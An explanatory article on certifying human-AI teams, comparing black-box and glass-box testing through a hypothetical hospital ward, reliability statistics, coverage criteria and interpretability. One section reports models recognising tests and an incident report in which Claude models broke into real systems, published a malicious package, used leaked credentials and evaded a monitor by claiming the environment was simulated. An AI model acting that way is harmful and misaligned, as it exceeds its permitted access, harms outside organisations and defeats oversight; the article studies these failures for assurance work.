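# Certifying Human-Machine Teams: Why Black-Box and Glass-Box Testing Can Give False Confidence

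## What is certified when people and AI work as a team

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that share a task and adjust to each other's actions. Armed forces, aviation companies and hospitals are building or already using such teams, and where a mistake can injure someone, an authority usually has to approve the team first. Certification is a formal, evidence-based decision that people may use something for a stated task under stated conditions. Much of the evidence comes from methods engineers developed to test software by itself. A team can do well on all these tests and still be unsafe, because people change how they work when they have an AI beside them, and because one member's error can cause another's.

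### The claim behind a certificate

A certificate for a team is a claim that a particular team, doing a particular task under particular conditions, causes harm less often than a set limit. No test result counts for or against that claim until someone has specified the team, task, conditions and limit.

Approval usually applies to a machine, so certificates most often leave the team vague. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, assigns the required level of assurance to the AI-based system or subsystem, according to how much safety depends on it. It covers people through requirements on training, workload and oversight. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

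"These conditions" include the full context of use, which the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines to include who the users are, what they do, how people and machines divide the work, and how varied and complex the situations can get. Engineers cannot learn most of this from a design document, so they need to observe the work in the field and interview the people who do it.

A requirement can use a comparison instead of a number, such as "at least as good as a person working alone". The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises caution with such requirements because they leave open whether the person is the best one or the average one, and whether the system has to match peak performance, match average performance, or only have fewer serious failures.

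The following example and its figures are invented. On a hospital ward at night, an AI reads each patient's record and rates the risk that the patient will get dangerously worse before morning as high or low. A nurse sees the ratings and decides whom to visit. On each visit she measures pulse, breathing and blood pressure and enters the numbers in the record, and the AI then rates the patient again. In every 1,000 patient-nights (one patient on the ward for one night), 50 patients get worse. On old records, the AI rated 45 of those 50 high. It also rated 100 of the other 950 high, and visits to them would take up the nurse's time. Nurses working from the charts without the AI picked out 40 of the 50. A miss is a patient who gets worse without a timely visit, and the hospital wants fewer than 2 misses per 1,000 patient-nights. The claim to be certified is therefore that the ward's night nurses,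 using this AI to choose whom to visit, miss fewer than 2 patients per 1,000 patient-nights.

### Teammates and tools

Whether the nurse and the AI are a team depends on the definition used. Julie Obenauer Motley, an analyst at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, discusses the problem in *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming*, a commentary from the Washington policy institute Brookings for officials who oversee military programmes. Under one set of criteria she quotes, a machine teammate must pursue the same goals as the humans, be able to change the current state of affairs, and coordinate its actions with theirs. A tool handles inputs rather than goals, needs direct instruction, and completes only the functions assigned to it. This distinction is hard to apply in practice. Motley cites MAGIC CARPET as an example of existing teaming.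 It makes hundreds of small corrections during a landing on an aircraft carrier while the pilot maintains the flight path, and it could count as a tool under those criteria.

Regulators need a firmer rule, and EASA's is based on who decides and acts. If the person makes every decision and carries out every action, the AI is giving assistance (Level 1). Teaming (Level 2) begins when the system can select and carry out actions automatically, with the person able to oversee and override it. EASA divides teaming into cooperation, in which the AI helps the user reach the user's own goal under a fixed division of tasks, and collaboration, in which the two work towards a shared goal and can reassign tasks as they go. The ward's AI only advises, so by this rule it assists the nurse and the two are not a team.

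Researchers use the word more freely. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 54 experiments from 53 papers by how the members depended on each other, divided roles, led and communicated. In the largest group, 18 studies, one AI advised one person who made the final decision, as on the ward. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, define ten related terms, and rate the machine's autonomy as low to medium in "human-machine teaming" but high in "human-AI teaming systems".

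For certification, whether the AI is called a tool matters less than how the nurse and the AI depend on each other. The nurse chooses her visits partly from the AI's ratings, and the AI's next rating depends on what she measured. Changing either the nurse or the AI may change the number of missed patients, so that number measures the performance of the pair. Calling the AI a tool changes which of EASA's objectives an applicant has to meet, but it doesn't change the nurse's habits.

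The variety of teams also limits what a certifier can learn from published experiments. Hughes and Habli found that the advisory arrangement had almost nothing in common with teams in which a person and an AI share the same role, as when they play the football video game *Rocket League* together. They doubt that findings about one apply to the other. Games were the most common application in their sample.

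### Two kinds of test

Black-box testing means giving a system inputs and checking its outputs against what is required, without looking inside. Suppose a program calculates how fast a pump should deliver a drug. The tester uses the written requirements to pick body weights and doses, including some at the limits and some that make no sense, and compares each answer with the right one. The test oracle is the rule or person that decides whether an answer is correct. The method developed alongside approvals of fixed software, where written requirements determine the right answer and the program doesn't change after it passes. Testers can check the ward's AI in much the same way by running it on old records and comparing its ratings with what happened to the patients, though the results cover only the cases they tried.

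Glass-box testing, also called white-box testing, uses knowledge of a system's internal structure to choose and judge tests. A tester who reads the pump program might find a separate branch for very small infants and write a test that reaches it. Testers can then use code coverage, the share of the program's structure that the tests have exercised, to decide when to stop. Glass-box testing also suits the approval of fixed software with written requirements, because a programmer wrote each branch for a reason and a reviewer can trace it back to a requirement. This tracing is much harder in a machine-learning model, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of learned numbers, most of which have no clear meaning individually.

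With conventional software, an approver can learn a lot about the whole from good results on the parts. Engineers split the system's requirements into requirements for each component, so that if every component meets its own, the system should meet the overall ones. The Department of Defense guidebook accordingly treats the move from component to system as posing no special difficulty when human-written rules define everything a program does. EASA cautions that the behaviour of systems that learn from data may be hard to describe fully in this way. The method fails completely for the nurse, because nobody can derive from her job description how many low-rated charts she will open at four in the morning.

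### From test results to real use

A certifier with good results from both kinds of test still has to infer that the whole team will work because the tested parts did, and that results from the tested conditions will hold in real use.

Let c be a kind of situation, p(c) the share of real use it makes up, and h(c) the rate at which the team causes harm in it. The shares p(c) together form the operational profile. The overall rate of harm is the sum of p(c) × h(c) over all situations, and the certifier claims that this sum is below a limit X. If nobody has watched the team at work, the certifier has to infer h(c) from tests of its members. If the tests covered only some situations, or covered them in the wrong proportions, the certifier has to infer the overall rate of harm in real use.

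On the ward, the AI alone misses 5 of the 50 patients who get worse, and a nurse alone misses one in five. If she visits every patient the AI rates high and reads the other charts as carefully as she did without the AI, she should catch 4 of the AI's 5 misses. The team would then miss 1 patient per 1,000 patient-nights, which is within the limit. But if she opens few of the low-rated charts once she has the ratings, and catches only 1 of the 5, the team misses 4 and the claim is false, even though every test result used to support it was correct.

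The prediction could also be wrong even if her habits don't change. It assumes that the patients the AI misses are no harder for her to catch than any others, but their charts may well look ordinary to everybody.

Motley writes in the Brookings commentary that what evaluators learn about individual teammates "does not extrapolate to the team as a whole", since teammates are likely to behave differently when they interact. Similarly, according to the Department of Defense guidebook, assessing each member is fairly ordinary work, but testing their interaction requires unfamiliar measures, many of which are still under development.

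Brookings illustrates the step from test to use with an operator who is told that her machine teammate is 90% accurate. The machine recognises objects well in clear weather but may fail every time in poor visibility. If it is always right in clear weather and always wrong otherwise, a 90% score means that one test in ten took place in poor visibility. On a coast where half the days are foggy, the same machine would be only 50% accurate because the operational profile has changed.

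A passed test can also mislead when the system got the right result for the wrong reason. Motley imagines a vision system that confuses two buildings and picks the wrong one for an airstrike, but that building happens to hold enemy fighters too. The mission succeeds, and the operators may never learn of the error. This is why the Department of Defense guidance treats good outcomes as weak evidence of how a system will perform in new conditions, unless testers also find out whether the decisions behind those outcomes had valid grounds.

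Either inference can fail while the other holds. Having real nurses use the AI on a simulated ward would show how they work with it, but only for patients that somebody selected. Running the AI on a real ward with its output hidden from the nurses would test it on real patients without showing how nurses react to it.

False confidence is belief in a team's safety that is stronger than the evidence supports. It arises when one of the two inferences fails and the certificate stands anyway. This can happen even if the team is safer than what it replaced. Nurses alone miss 10 patients in 1,000, so a team that misses 4 is a large improvement, but a hospital that was promised fewer than 2 may have cut its night staff because of that promise. It can also happen when no one gets hurt. If the ward's nurses happen to be unusually careful and miss only 1, a certificate based on the separate tests was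 still a guess that turned out to be right. Certifiers get little help in judging how large a guess they are making because, as the Brookings commentary notes, there is no agreed standard for how much testing these teams need, or what kind.

### Emergent behaviour and cascading failure

People who write about teams and complex systems often call surprises of this sort emergent behaviour. Such behaviour can arise without anything extra inside the team, though the term can suggest otherwise. The Department of Defense glossary gives the example of a phone line with a delay, on which people tend to start talking at the same moment and then fall silent at the same moment. The delay produces this pattern between speakers who don't otherwise have the habit. The glossary's definition depends on system behaviour being "not readily predictable" from knowledge of the components, which leaves it unclear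 who is predicting and how hard they tried.

Emergent behaviour is team behaviour that separate tests of the members do not predict, and it can be measured as the gap between the predicted result and the actual one. On the ward, the prediction was 1 miss per 1,000 patient-nights and the team had 4, so the gap is 3. Somebody has to write down the prediction before the team starts work, and then count misses for long enough. A team with a true rate of 1 miss per 1,000 patient-nights would still have 4 or more in about 2% of runs of that length by luck alone.

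The gap can also be favourable, as when an AI's warning prompts a nurse to notice something that neither would have caught alone. It also depends on how good the prediction is. A tester who knows that nurses open fewer low-rated charts could have predicted 4 misses from the start. The gap would then be zero, even though the same number of patients would go unvisited.

In a cascading failure, one team member's error causes errors by others, which differs from two members happening to be wrong at the same time. For example, someone might mistype a patient's blood pressure early in the evening, so that a dangerous value looks normal. The AI then rates the patient as low risk. The nurse sees the low rating and visits other patients instead, so she takes no new measurements. Without new data, the AI keeps the rating low, and the next nurse sees the same rating when the shift changes. A test of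 the AI alone might not count even the first rating as a mistake, because the rating was correct for the blood pressure entered.

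## Black-box testing: what trials from the outside can show

A black-box tester needs a supply of cases and a way to judge the results. The tester can treat the ward's AI alone as the box and run it on old records. The tester can also treat the nurse and the AI together as the box, give them patients to look after, and count the misses.

### Choosing cases and judging results

Testers start from the requirements and write at least one test case for each. The ward's AI might have to update a patient's rating within a minute of a new measurement, reject a pulse of 900, and give a high rating to at least 90% of the patients who get worse. A few cases will check the time limit and the impossible pulse. The 90% requirement needs many more, because a percentage can't be estimated reliably from a few cases.

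Nobody can try every record, so testers divide the inputs into classes that the system should treat alike, such as complete records and records with no blood pressure, and try a few from each. Programmers often make mistakes at the edges of a class, for instance by writing "more than" where they meant "at least", so testers add cases on and just either side of each boundary. An AI that learned from data has no written thresholds to test. A tester can still change a patient's pulse by one beat per minute and see whether the rating changes, though some changes will be correct.

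Some faults appear only when two conditions coincide, such as a missing blood pressure reading in a patient who has just changed wards. Ten conditions with three settings each give 59,049 combinations, but fewer than 20 well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings. Those tests may still miss a fault that appears only when three or four conditions coincide.

Cases like these are good for finding faults, but they don't show how often the system will fail in real use. A system that passes 500 hand-picked boundary cases could fail often or rarely on an ordinary night. To estimate the failure rate, the tester has to draw cases at random from the operational profile, so that each situation comes up about as often in testing as it does in use.

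The old records used as the test oracle for the ward's AI can make a correct high rating look like a false alarm when a nurse's timely treatment kept the patient stable.

Black-box testing doesn't require access to a system's design, so a hospital can run the same cases on products from rival makers who keep their designs secret. The hospital learns what each product does, which may differ from what its designers intended. One confirmed failure refutes a claim that a system never fails in that way. Trials without failures are harder to interpret, because the claim they support depends on how many were run.

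### What a clean run proves

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, and no trial affects another. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. After n clean trials, the tester wants to know how large p could be before such a run became implausible. The usual cut-off is a 5% chance, which gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If the rate were any higher, a clean run of that length would happen less than one time in twenty.

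The ward's limit is 2 misses per 1,000 patient-nights, so the nurses and the AI would need about 1,500 patient-nights without a miss. That would take a 30-bed ward 50 nights. But a team whose true rate is 1 miss per 1,000 patient-nights, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of doing this. To avoid rejecting most good teams, the hospital has to allow some misses and run a longer trial. It could accept up to 12 misses in 10,000 patient-nights, which would take about eleven months. A team exactly at the limit would then pass about 4% of the time, and the team at half the limit about 79%.

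### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Aviation uses far stricter limits. The most frequently quoted, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. The target is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years at that rate would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets the limit would take about 3 billion failure-free hours of testing, or roughly 340,000 years with one machine and 340 years with a thousand.

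Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met it would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Observing one failure would take, on average, more than a million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

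They also examined two ways to reduce the amount of testing. One is for engineers to fix each fault as they find it and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

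Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But separate teams' programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Shared failures can be common enough to invalidate the estimate yet too rare to appear in a century of testing. The earlier prediction of 1 miss per 1,000 patient-nights on the ward also assumed independence.

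Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can process them fast. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. The ward's AI qualifies because it can work through years of old records quickly. A nurse can't work through simulated nights that fast, so the exception doesn't apply when the test includes her.

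Littlewood and Strigini asked how much confidence an observer can reasonably have in a system after a test without failures. If the observer starts with no useful opinion about the failure rate, the probability of another t hours without failure after t₀ failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the probability of another 1,000 is therefore one half, and an observer who wants the same probability for a billion more hours must already have seen a billion. An observer with a strong prior belief in the system's reliability could test for less time, but most of the final confidence would then come from that belief. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether the developer's past successes, mathematical proofs and experience with similar products could justify such a belief, and concluded that these only slightly raise the level of reliability anyone can demonstrate.

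Regulators have dealt with this in different ways. The guidance for airliner software that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical failure rate for software and relies on good development practice. British nuclear guidance of the same period did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 for safety-related electronic systems highly recommends statistical testing at the standard's strictest level, but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

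Giving up on numbers altogether also has drawbacks. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard in that case may miss chances to reduce risk. The 1993 arguments rule out testing as proof of extreme reliability, but a trial lasting months could still establish the ward's 0.2% figure.

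### When trials are not independent

The 3/n rule assumes each trial brings new information. Running the same record twice through an AI that always gives the same answer adds none. People cause a similar but less obvious problem.

Suppose 30 nurses work in a simulator, and each sees 100 patients who are getting worse but whom the AI has wrongly rated low. The nurses catch every error. With no misses in 3,000 cases, the rule puts the rate at which nurses miss the AI's errors below 0.1%. But each nurse brings the same habits to all 100 of her cases. A nurse who always opens low-rated charts will tend to catch all 100 errors, so her later successes add little evidence beyond the first few.

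Statisticians describe this similarity with a within-nurse correlation, written ρ. At 0, a nurse's result on one case carries no information about her others. At 1, all her cases turn out the same way. When misses are rare, a correlation of 0.2 means roughly that a nurse who has missed one patient has a one-in-five chance of missing any other given patient. With m cases per nurse, the trial shrinks by a factor called the design effect:

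1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8.

The 3,000 cases are therefore worth about 3,000 / 20.8, or 144 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%.

This is an approximation, because statisticians developed the design effect for the uncertainty of an average, not for a run of no failures. The correlation also has to come from earlier studies or from judgement, because a trial without any misses gives no information about how misses cluster. A simple example gives nearly the same answer, though. Suppose one nurse in ten misses a fifth of such patients and the others miss none. The overall miss rate is 2%, but about 4% of random groups of 30 nurses would include none of the nurses who miss patients.

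Adding more cases from the same nurses hardly helps. With 1,000 cases per nurse, the trial has 30,000 cases, but they are equivalent to only about 149 independent ones. If the hospital instead recruits 300 nurses for 10 cases each, the total is still 3,000, but those cases are equivalent to about 1,070 independent ones, and the bound falls to 0.28%.

Whether the correction matters depends on the claim. The ward can tolerate a 2.1% miss rate in these cases because it stays within its limit as long as the nurses miss fewer than two in five of the AI's errors. But this trial would not support certifying a miss rate below one in a thousand.

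### Oracles, averages and changing use

There is no agreed standard for judging good teamwork. Suppose a nurse opens a chart that the AI rated low, finds nothing wrong and moves on. She may have wasted two minutes or made a sensible check. Another nurse overrules the AI to visit a patient who turns out to be fine, while another patient gets worse. The hospital counts a miss, though her decision may have been right given what she knew. Experienced nurses could disagree about both cases.

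The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a separate volume from its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, lists subjective and untestable requirements among the main difficulties in testing autonomous systems. Without a testable requirement, a tester has no basis for judging whether the system behaved correctly.

Counting only final outcomes avoids some of these disputes, but it makes the system's individual parts harder to judge. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an alarm that warns a plant operator of danger. Its effect on overall risk depends on how often it misses a danger, how often it gives a false alarm, how it presents the warning and how well the operators are trained. A new alarm with a better detection score could therefore make the plant less safe.

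An average can also hide a condition in which the system always fails, as with the machine that could not recognise objects in fog. The 5 patients the ward's AI misses could be unrelated, or they could be all the worsening patients who take beta blockers, heart drugs that can keep the pulse from rising as a patient gets sicker. The nurse may miss them too, because she sees the same reassuring pulse.

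Testers can look for such groups by reporting results separately for each condition, but each group then needs enough trials of its own. Bounding the failure rate at 0.1% in each of 20 groups takes 60,000 trials without a failure. Covering combinations of conditions takes far more, because nine conditions with ten settings each give a billion combinations, and twelve give a trillion.

In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 study for the US Department of Defense, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues conclude that testers of complex autonomous systems cannot cover even a representative sample of the possible combinations. Random sampling does not help, because nobody is likely to know how often each combination will occur. When the system shares the work with people, the number of combinations grows even faster. They therefore conclude that black-box tests and measures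 of mission success cannot by themselves show that such a system makes decisions dependably. They exempt simple functions such as anti-lock brakes, which respond to a few easily understood signals.

Even a well-sampled operational profile can go out of date once people start using the system. The hospital tested its AI on old records from nurses who worked without it. Suppose those nurses measured every patient every four hours. If nurses with the AI start measuring low-rated patients only every eight hours, the AI will work from older data than it ever did in the tests. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability can vary considerably from one user to another, and that when they wrote, no method existed for predicting reliability in one environment from tests in another.

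Testers often distort the profile for practical reasons. On the ward, only about one low-rated chart in 170 belongs to a patient who is getting worse. At that rate, each nurse would have to review about 17,000 low-rated charts to see 100 such patients. A simulator has to show these cases much more often, and a nurse who keeps finding these errors may start looking for them.

### AI agents and the appearance of a test

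A trial is useful only if the system behaves in it as it would in real use. But every trial differs from real use in that the system is being tested. A drug pump cannot detect this difference, but an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, sometimes can, and may then behave differently.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions came from tests and which from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rank a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest commercial model from each company beat its predecessors. These scores measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it would notice unprompted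 or act differently if it did.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to do so, but this proves only that such a model is possible. The paper also cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of test awareness was measured.

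One outside evaluator has already declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, because the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Li and colleagues recommend that testers report, along with their results, how recognisable their tests are.

The opposite mistake, treating a real situation as a test, led to intrusions in 2026. In September the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. All four happened during security tests in which the model had to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, each model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

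In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the environment as a simulation. Investigators later showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

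Misreading the situation only partly explains what happened. Anthropic replayed the point just before the model committed to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. With those signs, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, as before. It abandoned that route only when told unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

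In its first account, in July, Anthropic said the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. By September, the company thought it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about their beliefs.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company then built a simulated version of the task, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. The automated tester was trying to provoke harm, which probably raised all three figures. The newer models took these actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A certifier can't tell from such runs how often they would take such actions on a real hospital's network.

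One of Anthropic's oracles, an AI monitor meant to catch sabotage and unusually reckless actions, also failed. When the company tested it, the monitor flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did in the original incident. The model had repeatedly stated that nothing was real, which led the monitor to treat the actions as permitted. When investigators removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

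In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low" rather than "very low" because the incidents had made it less certain.

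## Glass-box testing: what inspecting code and models can show

Suppose the hospital gives each patient a bedside pulse sensor and adds an audible alert to the ward's AI. A short conventional program reads the AI's rating and decides when to sound the alert. A black-box tester can set up situations and listen for the alert. A glass-box tester can also read the program and see which parts the tests have never reached.

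### Three measures of coverage

The program sounds the alert when this rule is true:

(risk is high AND the alert is not silenced) OR the sensor has failed.

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. If the program consists of this rule and an instruction to sound the alert, one test with a high-risk patient, an unsilenced alert and a working sensor executes all of it. Branch coverage, which aviation engineers call decision coverage, also requires each decision to come out both true and false, so the tester adds a low-risk patient for whom the alert should stay quiet. Both measures are then 100%, but a program that checked only the risk, not the silence button or the sensor, would pass both tests.

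Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter because the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same. According to *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), this generally takes at least n + 1 tests for n conditions, so the alert needs four. The letters below give the three conditions in order, with T for true and F for false.

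| Test | Risk is high | Alert is not silenced | Sensor has failed | Alert should sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | yes |
| FTF | false | true | false | no |
| TFF | true | false | false | no |
| TFT | true | false | true | yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in the risk, TTF and TFF only in the silencing, and TFF and TFT only in the sensor. The alert sounds in one test of each pair and stays quiet in the other, so the four tests give full coverage.

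Testing every combination of n conditions takes 2^n tests, which is only eight here. But Hayhurst and colleagues found decisions with 36 or more conditions in real airliner software. At 100 tests per second, testing every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

Those few tests can miss a mistake. Suppose the programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place:

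risk is high AND (the alert is not silenced OR the sensor has failed).

This program gives the right answer in all four tests, which together achieve full MC/DC of the faulty code. But if the sensor fails on a low-risk patient, the alert does not sound. A tester who started from the written requirement that a sensor failure must always trigger the alert would probably have tested that case.

### Coverage in aircraft certification

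The aviation software standard DO-178C, which American and European authorities accept as a basis for approval, therefore starts from requirements. It requires more coverage for software whose failure could do more harm. Software is Level A if its failure could prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely, and this level requires MC/DC. Level B requires branch coverage, and Level C requires statement coverage. The previous edition, DO-178B, had the same coverage requirements.

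Testers first write and run tests based on the requirements, then measure coverage. If some code never ran, they have to find out why. They may have forgotten a test, the requirements may be incomplete, or the code may do something nobody asked for. Hayhurst and colleagues warn against writing new tests from the code to fill the gap. A tester who does this tends to accept whatever the code does as correct, and can't discover a requirement that the programmer forgot. Hayhurst and colleagues also avoid the term "white-box testing" because it hides the connection between coverage and requirements.

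Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* describes an industry survey in which many developers considered MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. Companies rarely publish their test results, so for a long time neither side of the argument over MC/DC had much evidence.

Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, tested about 6,000 lines of software that controlled the orientation of a scientific satellite. They ran black-box tests first, measured coverage, and then added tests until they reached MC/DC. Much of the code that the black-box tests had missed handled errors, such as a faulty sensor reading.

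One fault involved the satellite's solar panels. Programmers first recorded their state as 0 for folded and 1 for open. Later they gave each of the four panels its own bit, which made "all open" 15, but one part of the program still checked for 1, so it kept using the figures for a satellite with folded panels after the panels opened. The two sets of figures were so similar that the simulated satellite still passed the black-box tests. The fault was found because the check never came out true.

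Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of all testing time. Branch coverage would have been enough to find the panel fault, though a less serious fault appeared only under MC/DC. Dupuy and Leveson acknowledge that results from one program aren't conclusive, and that MC/DC has no direct link to safety requirements. Still, every test they added concerned an important feature of the software.

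### Coverage of a neural network

The AI that supplies the ratings is a neural network. It multiplies the numbers in a patient's record by learned weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to each sum, and repeats this through many layers. Practically the same instructions run for every patient, so testing the network on a single record can execute almost all the code. This would be true even if the weights were random and the ratings worthless.

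To take the weights into account, Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017). Neurons are the units that compute the sums, and neuron coverage is the share of them whose output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. In the networks these researchers examined, ten random inputs executed all the code but activated at most about a third of the neurons. Other researchers then either divided each neuron's output range into bands and counted how many the tests reached, or adapted MC/DC to neurons in neighbouring layers.

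Harel-Canada and colleagues found in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) that increasing neuron coverage could produce test sets that revealed fewer defects and whose inputs were less natural.

The reasoning that makes branch coverage useful also doesn't apply to this measure. A programmer writes a branch to handle one kind of case, so a test of that branch is some evidence about other cases of the same kind. But two patients' records can activate the same neurons and still get different ratings, because the rating depends on how strongly each neuron responds. Even very similar inputs can give different results. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes images altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change a classifier's answer.

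Developers of current models mainly use "coverage" to mean the range of situations they have tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed sets of tests for known problems, observation of models during training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI says nobody can test a model in every environment, and that it is still working out how well results carry over to unfamiliar ones. In one of its studies, some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The Department of Defense likewise recommends comprehensive tests of the whole system when autonomous systems have machine-learning components, because there may be no theory that consistently predicts those components' outputs. All this evidence is black-box, or close to it, and has the same limits as other black-box tests.

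### What researchers can read inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal activity means. If they could do this completely and reliably, a certifier could review the ward's AI in somewhat the same way she reviews the alert program.

Mechanistic interpretability has had several reversals. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers began matching combinations of neurons with concepts in 2023. By 2024 and 2025, different teams got different maps of the same model, and a combination that supposedly stood for "God" could respond to text with no logical connection to religion. A certifier could hardly rely on a map that another team couldn't reproduce.

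In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued that much of the confusion came from poor tools. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in the early language model GPT-2 XL. Using modern AI tools, he now found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. The figure was roughly 90% in preliminary audits of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work important but cautions that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

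Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of a model, since a neuron with a harmless meaning may do something quite different in combination with others. His objection matters more for certification than the percentages do. A developer can use a partial account to improve a model, but a certifier has to rule out harmful behaviour, which could come from the part nobody has explained.

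Two leading interpretability teams have lowered or changed their goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from reverse-engineering whole models to practical problems on which it could measure progress. Anthropic's team has made a similar change, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published in December. It had aimed to explain networks fully by breaking them into understandable components, but this proved difficult. It now concentrates on safety work that should be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

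Part of the reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads only what a model writes may therefore miss more. Researchers have had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

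Interpretability can already help with narrower questions. Suppose analysts discover that the ward's AI gives higher ratings to patients whom nurses measure more often. This clue helped the AI score well on the old records, because nurses took more measurements when they were worried. Once nurses use the ratings to decide whom to measure, however, the frequency of measurement partly reflects the AI's own earlier ratings. A test on old records wouldn't reveal this problem. The hospital could retrain the AI without the clue or have nurses measure every patient on a fixed schedule. But if the analysts had found nothing, the certifier couldn't conclude that the AI used no such clues.

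### Understanding a design and guarding what nobody understands

Nobody can run an aircraft's software for a billion hours before approving it, yet the airliners that authorities approve have a good safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute this to engineers' understanding of the design. Engineers identify the hazards, write requirements that address them, and show that the specification meets the requirements and the code meets the specification. They also show that any code not linked to a requirement is harmless. They present this reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument supported by evidence.

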